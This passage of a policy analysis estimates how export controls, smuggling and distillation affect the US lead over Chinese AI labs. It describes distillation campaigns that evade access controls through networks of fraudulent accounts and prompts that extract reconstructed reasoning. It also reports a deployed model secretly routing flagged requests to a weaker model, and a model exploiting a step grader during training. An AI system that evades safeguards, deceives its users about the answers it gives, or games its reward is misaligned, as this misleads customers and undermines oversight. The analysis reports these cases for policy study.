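Smuggling accounts for some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with alleged diversions totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, drawn from indictments and press investigations. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch then allowed for false allegations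 and assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected roughly a quarter of all smuggling, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. As a check, it multiplied the number of resellers inside China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

The detection rate is largely a guess, but trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

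Without the smuggled chips, China would have had two-thirds of its actual compute. At G = 50, smuggling therefore shortened the delay by a little over a month, or by about two and a half months if the true number of smuggled chips was 1.6 million.

Huawei also got around the controls by using a front company to have Taiwan's TSMC make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. RAND estimates they are equivalent to roughly a million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

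None of these totals include chips rented abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic competes with both companies and wants the practice stopped, but the report is plausible because the practice was generally legal until the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, so the companies had little reason to avoid it. No good public estimate exists of how much compute Chinese firms rent. If they rented as much as they had at home, their delay would be two months shorter, and the new rule could restore some of the lost delay.

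A country can also put a larger share of its chips into one model. Lennart Heim, who wrote RAND's 2025 commentary, argues that this is why export controls constrain an entire ecosystem more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still train a flagship model, but it has fewer chips left for everything else. Fewer companies can work at the frontier, and those that do can train fewer models at once, try fewer approaches, and must spread their fixed costs over fewer users. Heim expected China to match American models in 2025 and thought this would matter little, because the United States could still deploy AI far more widely.

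If the follower concentrates more of its compute on its best model than the leader does, R falls for that model but not for the country as a whole. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute and spends a tenth of it on its best model, while the follower spends three-tenths. The ratio for that model is 3.3, and the delay falls from seven months to less than four. Such a difference in shares would be enough to explain the gap of early 2026 without any smuggling or copying, although nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual shares.

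Heim's prediction of parity was premature by Epoch's index, on which Chinese models still trailed at the end of 2025. His distinction also weakens over time, because laboratories use current experiments to develop the methods for their next flagship model. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A laboratory that cut its experiments to train one large model would probably have a weaker next generation.

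Rivals can close some of the remaining gap through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that this can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one. Subtracting the full effect from the seven months would count some of it twice, because the estimate of software progress already includes some of the gains from distillation.

### How much of the lead comes from the controls

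The formula gives the delay caused by the whole difference in compute, whatever produced it. American firms would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even under free trade. If R₁ is the ratio with controls and R₀ the ratio without them, then

added lead = ln(R₁/R₀) / ln(G)

R₁ is about seven. R₀ can't be observed, but Nvidia's revenue offers a clue. According to McGuire's analysis, the company earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If China had gone on to acquire 22% of the world's AI compute instead of 10%, and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the United States would have had 62%, making R₀ a little under three. The added lead is then about three months at G = 50, two months if software improves at the fast end of Epoch's range, and five months if it improves at the slow end.

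A revenue share from before the AI boom is a crude guide to what Chinese firms would have bought during it. McGuire says American cloud companies now invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he blames the lack of chips. Low revenue is another possible reason, as Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Chinese firms could have afforded only enough chips to bring the ratio down to five, the controls added about one month.

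Counting the controls on chipmaking tools raises the estimate. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019, it would have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. China might then have had nearly as much compute as the United States. If so, the controls would account for almost all of the six-month lead.

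The same method can estimate the effect of individual decisions. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Adding them to China's stock, which was probably close to 3 million H100-equivalents by then, would shorten the delay by two or three weeks. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than its own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Such a sale would also double China's stock and shorten the American lead by about two months.

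These numbers are small compared with the leads that advocates of tighter controls have in mind. Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off smuggling, offshore rental and distillation. At G = 50, chips alone would need a ratio of 50 to 2,500 to produce that lead. At G = 10, the slow end of Epoch's range, a ratio of 10 to 100 would be enough. Stopping distillation would help by slowing the follower's software progress, but the upper half of Anthropic's range still looks out of reach unless the nature of AI progress changes.

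In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that a lead of more than one or two years was "unrealistic", however tough the controls (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*). He judged DeepSeek's algorithmic innovations to be real and some of them new. He also pointed to smuggling, the poaching of skilled staff and heavy government investment. He still thought export controls might be the best way to preserve a narrow lead.

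No gap so far has exceeded Allen's upper limit. The largest on Epoch's index since 2023 was 14 months, and most were much smaller. But the toughest controls he had in mind have never been in force, so the limit remains untested.

### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

An added lead of three months is worth less if the same policy also ends China's need for foreign chips sooner. A ban on Nvidia's products gives Chinese chip designers customers they would otherwise have had to compete for. Epoch AI describes a cycle that could follow, in which laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's and run into software faults. Huawei fixes the faults and learns what frontier models need, which makes its next chip more attractive. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* also attributes the shape of Huawei's business to export controls and to growing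 official pressure on Chinese buyers to use local chips.

Huawei already compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* finds that a system of 384 Ascend chips has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's competing system of 72, although each Ascend is only a third as fast as an Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis considers Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in connecting them. But this doesn't solve Huawei's supply problem. McGuire estimates that Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027 even on generous assumptions, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 of its own.

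Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that selling Nvidia chips to China would do little to hold Huawei back, since Beijing can guarantee Huawei's sales by limiting imports. Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026 supports that argument.

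Much of this disagreement comes from treating two policies as one. Controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many Huawei can supply. Huawei currently has more demand than it can meet, so extra demand can't raise its output much. The tool controls have therefore probably slowed China's chip production more than the chip controls have accelerated it. The chip controls may still help Huawei later, because better software and more experienced engineers will be useful once the factories can produce more.

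### When could China close the compute gap?

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has less raw computing power than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI attributes this to the move from TSMC's factories to SMIC's, whose process is less reliable. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to get more working ones. Lim reports that Allen's sources estimate about 20% of SMIC's advanced chips work, while the *Financial Times* had suggested 40% for Huawei's AI chips.

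High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half use slower memory, and most of the others rely on stockpiled or smuggled parts. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that only to about 11%.

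Chinese memory production is growing quickly, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from about threefold to ninefold. As the memory shortage eases, slow chips become the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030, because SMIC can't print finer circuits without extreme ultraviolet machines and China is unlikely to produce its own before then.

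Even in an optimistic scenario, where China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold from 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should already make about seven times the midpoint of that range in 2028.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry, which packs more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It intends to use this method first in phones and then in an Ascend chip in 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines for stacking two layers, and Chinese customers have been buying them. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. But stacking hot, defect-prone AI processors is much harder than stacking phone chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits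 two years earlier.

Forecasts diverge after 2030. A contributor to the compute forecast for AI 2027, a widely read scenario, expected China to be well behind through 2027. Commenting on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the same forecaster saw a very serious chance that China would overtake the United States in both compute and frontier AI after 2030, because it might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography by then. Epoch AI also thinks the AI capabilities gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about what follows.

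The American lead from chips could therefore grow before it shrinks. If R rose from seven, its present value, to 25, the ratio in current production, the delay at G = 50 would rise from six months to ten. If China could use only chips with Chinese-made memory, at 1% of Nvidia's output, the delay would rise to 14 months. Smuggling, rental and licensed sales all reduce these delays. Once Chinese factories match American supply, R falls to 1 and the delay to zero. If the controls have brought that date forward, the American lead will from then on be smaller than it would have been without them.

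## How much can a follower copy by distillation?

Distillation probably brings a follower three to five months closer to the frontier. It helps most with skills such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The follower can't start until it has access to the stronger model, so a leader can delay copying by delaying release. Distillation shrinks the American lead, but it doesn't cancel the part that comes from denying China computing power, because Chinese laboratories would have reason to copy American models even if they had all the chips they wanted.

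### How it works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Before writing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the original form of distillation, the developer can see all of the teacher's probabilities and trains the student to match them by minimizing

L = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "large" 60% and "big" 35%, the student learns that both words fit.

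A rival who sends questions over the internet usually gets only the finished text. If the teacher wrote "large", the formula reduces to −log p(large), and the student doesn't learn what probability the teacher gave "big". Each answer therefore provides less information, and the rival needs more of them.

Access is the first obstacle, because Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that get around this with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another.

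The copier then sends prompts aimed at a particular skill. In Anthropic's example, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A single request like this looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Next the copier throws out bad answers. Software can run a piece of code to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical result with the known solution. The student then trains on the teacher's remaining answers, learning to predict them word by word.

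The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training reinforces the high-scoring attempts. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it can pick up methods the teacher never showed it. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. scaling01 also counts this as distillation, although the student copies no text.

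None of these techniques is improper in itself. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to rivals who use false accounts to get around its terms of service and regional restrictions.

### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

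OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a House committee. According to The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had disguised the source of their requests and written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, Euronext reported. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. The operators wanted Claude's skills in software engineering and carrying out long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not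 immediately respond to a request for comment.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, backed the American companies in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

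In its reply, the ministry defends the technique but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The agencies' claim about strategy is hard to assess from outside. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published before the advisory, supports strong action against the copying but concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory depends on copying.

### What the answers would cost

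AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange on average. Exchanges where the model works through a large programming task would be much longer.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this is twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 costs $5 for input and $25 for output. The table applies the Opus price to every campaign, although the earlier ones copied older models. A short exchange has 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and a long one has 20,000 and 4,000.

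| Campaign | Exchanges | Cost if short | Cost if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $4,500 | $30,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $100,000 | $680,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $390,000 | $2.6 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $860,000 | $5.8 million |

The costs may be lower, since the agencies say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They would be higher if the exchanges were even longer. Even at ten times the largest figure, the answers would cost $58 million, far less than the $2.4 billion in licensed Nvidia chips that went to China in a single quarter. Raising prices would therefore do little to stop a large company from copying.

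### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable 5?

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

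Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation by asking whether Moonshot had really trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusation political and reckless and noted that a model's output isn't copyrighted. The copyright objection concerns whether copying would be theft, not whether it happened.

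Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model came out on 9 June, that Anthropic suspended it on 12 June after the US government put export controls on it, and that access returned on 1 July. At the pace of the alleged Alibaba campaign, a copier could have collected nearly two million answers in the three days before the suspension.

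Moonshot could not have built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers in five weeks. But it could have used them to improve a nearly finished model or to grade that model's outputs. It could also have relied on older Claude models, which Anthropic accused it in February of copying. The timing therefore makes it unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of K3's ability, but it doesn't rule out distillation.

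### What a student gains and fails to gain

DeepSeek measured the benefit of a teacher in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its R1 model. The researchers trained several smaller models, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1 and then filtered. For comparison, they separately trained the same Alibaba model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for good answers.

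| Test | Trained without a teacher | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47% | 73% | 80% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40% | 57% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55% | 62% | 72% |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the model trained alone and R1 in mathematics, 66% in programming and 43% in science. The distilled model had about a twentieth as many parameters as R1, which may explain much of the remaining gap. DeepSeek also owned R1 and could use its complete reasoning, which someone copying Claude would not normally see.

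A student model may need few examples. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues gathered 59,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, then kept the 1,000 they considered most useful. Training another 32-billion-parameter model on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its score on the same mathematics contest rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53%, one more correct answer out of 30 than with the selected 1,000.

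These students already knew a great deal of mathematics. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker students, with up to 13 billion parameters, on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the students' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the students had mainly picked up its style, and they improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and of skills that were rare in the copied answers. Starting with a better student helped more than adding copied answers.

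A follower therefore still needs a strong model of its own, and it gains most in the areas it asks the teacher about. It also can't copy answers the teacher refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that this is why K3 did poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. The explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking.

The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that, according to Kratsios of the White House, the copiers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell more cheaply.

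### Why copying takes time

A copier has to wait for access, collect answers, train on them and test the result. The leader controls the first of these delays. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, a public model of about the same general ability, show how long it can be:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get a version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
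| 7 April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | 108 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 127 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | 142 |

For 105 days, a rival with ordinary accounts could copy only weaker Claude models. Anthropic warned in its letter that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview. It might, but the 28.8 million exchanges in the alleged Alibaba campaign can't have included Fable 5's answers, because the campaign ended four days before Fable 5 came out.

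The later steps can be quick. MiniMax took a day to redirect its questions to a new model, the Alibaba campaign lasted about six weeks, and training on the answers takes far less time than building a model from scratch. A laboratory with a strong model and tested prompts could plausibly finish these steps in one or two months. If so, most of the minimum lag behind Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's decision to hold it back.

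Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rough check on this estimate. It became available in October, 52 days after the American model Fable 5.1 reached the same general score. That left little time to copy Fable 5.1 itself, so Moonshot probably relied mostly on its own research and perhaps on the outputs of older models.

Holding a model back delays a rival's copying but not its independent research. Even that delay disappears if another American company releases an equally good model, because the rival can copy that one instead. The developer also loses sales while it waits.

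### Does distillation undo compute denial?

Copying takes little computing power. If every exchange in the alleged Alibaba campaign was long, the dataset would total about 700 billion tokens. Assuming a frontier model's initial training covers 15 trillion tokens, one pass over the copied data would take about 5% as much compute, or 0.4% if the exchanges were short.

But the student needs that initial training first. Reinforcement learning with a teacher as grader also uses the follower's own chips, since the student has to produce every attempt. Anthropic therefore argues that tighter chip controls would impair distillation as well. A chip shortage would make it harder to build a capable student and to run large-scale reinforcement learning, but it would hardly hinder copying finished answers.

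The larger saving is in research, because a copier can skip some of the experiments a laboratory normally runs to find out which data and methods work. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid investing in their own data pipelines. The copier still doesn't learn how the leader trained its model, so it may need a new model to copy for each generation.

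Epoch AI thinks distillation can offset a "several-fold" shortage of compute. If that means three- to fivefold, and effective compute grows 50-fold a year, distillation gains a follower 3.4 to 4.9 months. Figures from Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic imply that the leader loses more, six to nine months. By the same formula, copying would have to offset a seven- to 19-fold shortage, and most of that range lies above the tenfold shortage that Epoch AI thinks copying can't overcome. Chhabra may know of distillation campaigns that outsiders don't, though his employer has a stake in the answer.

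The pace of Chinese progress doesn't settle how much a follower can copy by distillation. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation began then. But scaling01 doubts that the pace of improvement is a good way to date distillation, because following is easier than leading, laboratories can tune their models to visible tests, and the comparison selected the two fastest Chinese laboratories.

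Compute denial probably adds about three months to the American lead, and a loss of three to five months to distillation would be as large. But distillation would shorten the lead with or without the controls, so it doesn't cancel their effect. Suppose that without any copying the United States would lead by 12 months with controls and nine months without them. If copying takes four months off each, the leads are eight and five months, and the controls still add three.

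Moonshot's expectations suggest that a follower's delay depends on how many chips it has, even if it copies, so the controls can add to that delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Even if Moonshot copies American models on the scale that officials allege, it still needs chips to keep up its current pace of releases.

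Distillation also doesn't supply the chips needed to run a finished model. It could help a country run more copies only if the student model needed less computing power than the teacher.

### Countermeasures

Developers can make a model's answers less useful to copiers by hiding its reasoning or showing only a summary of it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Invented reasoning may differ from what the model really did, but a student model can still learn from it if it leads to the right answer.

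Anthropic also looks for coordinated traffic, shares what it finds with other companies, and has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often used. According to Seth, Chhabra said in July that the company was closing millions of accounts a week for helping with distillation. Closures on that scale are a sign of active enforcement, but also of how easily resellers open new accounts.

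The suspension of Fable 5 showed a weakness in account checks. The US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model because of a reported way around its safeguards, not because of distillation. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access for everyone.

To protect against copying, Fable 5's filters detected requests related to distillation or to building frontier models and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8 (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 curbs*). Anthropic initially hid some of these interventions from users. Western AI researchers objected that the company was secretly giving them worse answers, and within about two days it changed its approach but kept the restrictions. Secrecy hinders copiers, who waste time and money on answers from the wrong model, but it also misleads honest customers. The three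 security agencies say Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such defences, and switch automatically to another route when they are blocked.

The law on distillation is less clear than the rhetoric about it suggests. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that sending questions to a model doesn't count as exporting it, so existing export controls don't cover distillation.

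In a White House memo of 23 April, Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Defense One (2026) notes that the memo names no companies. The memo commits the administration to sharing information with American developers and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable, but it imposes no penalties.

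A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. It was introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Just Security explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The president could also freeze their assets.

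Just Security also notes that American AI companies share little information about copiers because they fear breaking antitrust law. Clearer government guidance could fix that. Copying between Chinese laboratories is harder to stop, because once one of them publishes an open-weight model trained on Claude's outputs, the others can learn from that model without using fraudulent accounts.

The countermeasures have not visibly lengthened the gap. On Raschka's measure, it shrank by a month between K3 and K3.1 Pro, although American companies had been tightening their defences since at least February. It might have shrunk more without those defences. The Business Times' sources said in late November that the crackdown on distillation and the new chip rule were threatening Chinese development, but no models trained under both restrictions have appeared yet.

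## How quickly do ideas reach rivals through papers, people and theft?

The main idea behind a new kind of AI model usually reaches rivals within months, even if its developer tries to keep it secret, so a lead that rests on ideas alone is short. Denying rivals computing power still has an effect, because they need chips to use an idea, and the most valuable ideas seem to help developers with many chips more than those with few.

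### What spreads, and how fast

Published methods, the news that something works, practical know-how and stolen files travel at very different speeds. The delays in the table are rough.

| What spreads | How it travels | Delay | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published method | Papers and open code | Days | Chips, data and engineers |
| The knowledge that something works | Product launches | None after the launch | The method |
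| Practical know-how | People who change jobs, gossip, trial and error | Months | Time to adapt it |
| Code or model weights | Theft | Hours, once a thief has access | Chips to train or run the model |

Knowing that something works is useful because a laboratory that has seen a rival succeed can put many people on the problem without fearing that it has no solution. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it from limited public information within seven months of its release.

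Know-how is harder to measure. In *How useful is the information you get*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the information gained by working inside an AI company is about as useful as hearing the industry's semi-public news and rumours 2.5 months early. The median answer from company staff was similar. A Chinese laboratory may wait longer for this information because it is further from San Francisco gossip.

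### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the training relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason. OpenAI also published the model's reasoning on several example problems, but did not explain the algorithm, how it rewarded the model, or which problems it used in training. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

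These hints narrowed the search considerably. *o1 A Technical Primer*, written while the method was still secret, repeats the observation that outsiders could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement alone.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 solved 80% of the problems on a contest mathematics test, compared with 45% for o1-preview and 74% for the full o1, whose scores OpenAI had published in September 2024. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72%, slightly below both OpenAI models. R1 was much worse than o1 at recalling facts, scoring 30% on one test where the December version of o1 scored 47%.

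DeepSeek still had to find a training method that worked, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two that failed. The researchers tried grading each step of the model's reasoning, but they struggled to define a step or to tell whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. They also tried a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, but language offers far more possible next moves than a board game, and the search got stuck.

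A simpler method succeeded. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and software rewarded those with the right result in the right format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the others:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method doesn't require examples of how to reason. This training alone raised the model's score on the contest mathematics test from 16% to 78%.

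The method also depended on model size. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to improve on the contest problems, and it saw large gains only after moving to models of 32 billion parameters or more. Small models could still benefit, since the same paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba reached 22% after similar training, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own tuned version. But a laboratory that could afford only small models might well have concluded that the idea didn't work.

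Once DeepSeek had the recipe, using it was quick. The two main reinforcement learning runs took 278 hours, or less than 12 days, on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, which excludes the much larger cost of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, and of earlier experiments. DeepSeek therefore spent most of the 130 days finding the recipe and finishing V3, which it released in December 2024.

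DeepSeek had also done some of the work before September. Its researchers had published the formula for comparing answers earlier in 2024, and the paper appears to date the experiment on Alibaba's small model to before o1's launch. If so, OpenAI's announcement confirmed a direction DeepSeek was already exploring, and a laboratory without that head start would have needed longer. o1's answers may also have helped a little. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't add any deliberately.

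DeepSeek then made far more public than OpenAI had. It released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, and it published the algorithm, the design of the rewards and the failed attempts, though some details appeared only in a later version of the paper. Other laboratories, including OpenAI, could then avoid repeating those failures.

Later followers have apparently caught up even faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI history into eras, each starting when a leading laboratory makes and deploys an advance. They find that in each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Their measure includes the effects of distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the speed-up comes from the spread of ideas.

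### Who publishes now?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, while the leading Chinese laboratories still publish most of theirs. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and chose not to. Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness" in July 2026, but in the same speech asked for security and control. Webster concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals.

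That could change soon. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought new rules might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a crackdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that Beijing will act once open models can seriously threaten Chinese computer systems.

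There is little sign so far that Chinese laboratories as a group are withholding their best models. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3 and then of its successor. But companies do change course. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after R1's success. Outsiders also can't see models that a laboratory has built but not announced.

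Denying rivals compute may itself encourage this openness. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot can reach users it couldn't serve itself. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips would have less reason to give its models away.

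Publishing a model's weights reveals less than publishing the method, because the weights don't show how the developer produced them. But Chinese laboratories have often published both, so ideas also flow from the follower to the leader. An American company that reads about a Chinese efficiency gain can apply it to many more chips than the Chinese laboratory has.

### Researchers who move and researchers who stay

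Know-how moves with people, and DeepSeek's staff are the best-studied example. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people behind the company's first five major papers. More than half of those with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of these had spent one year there.

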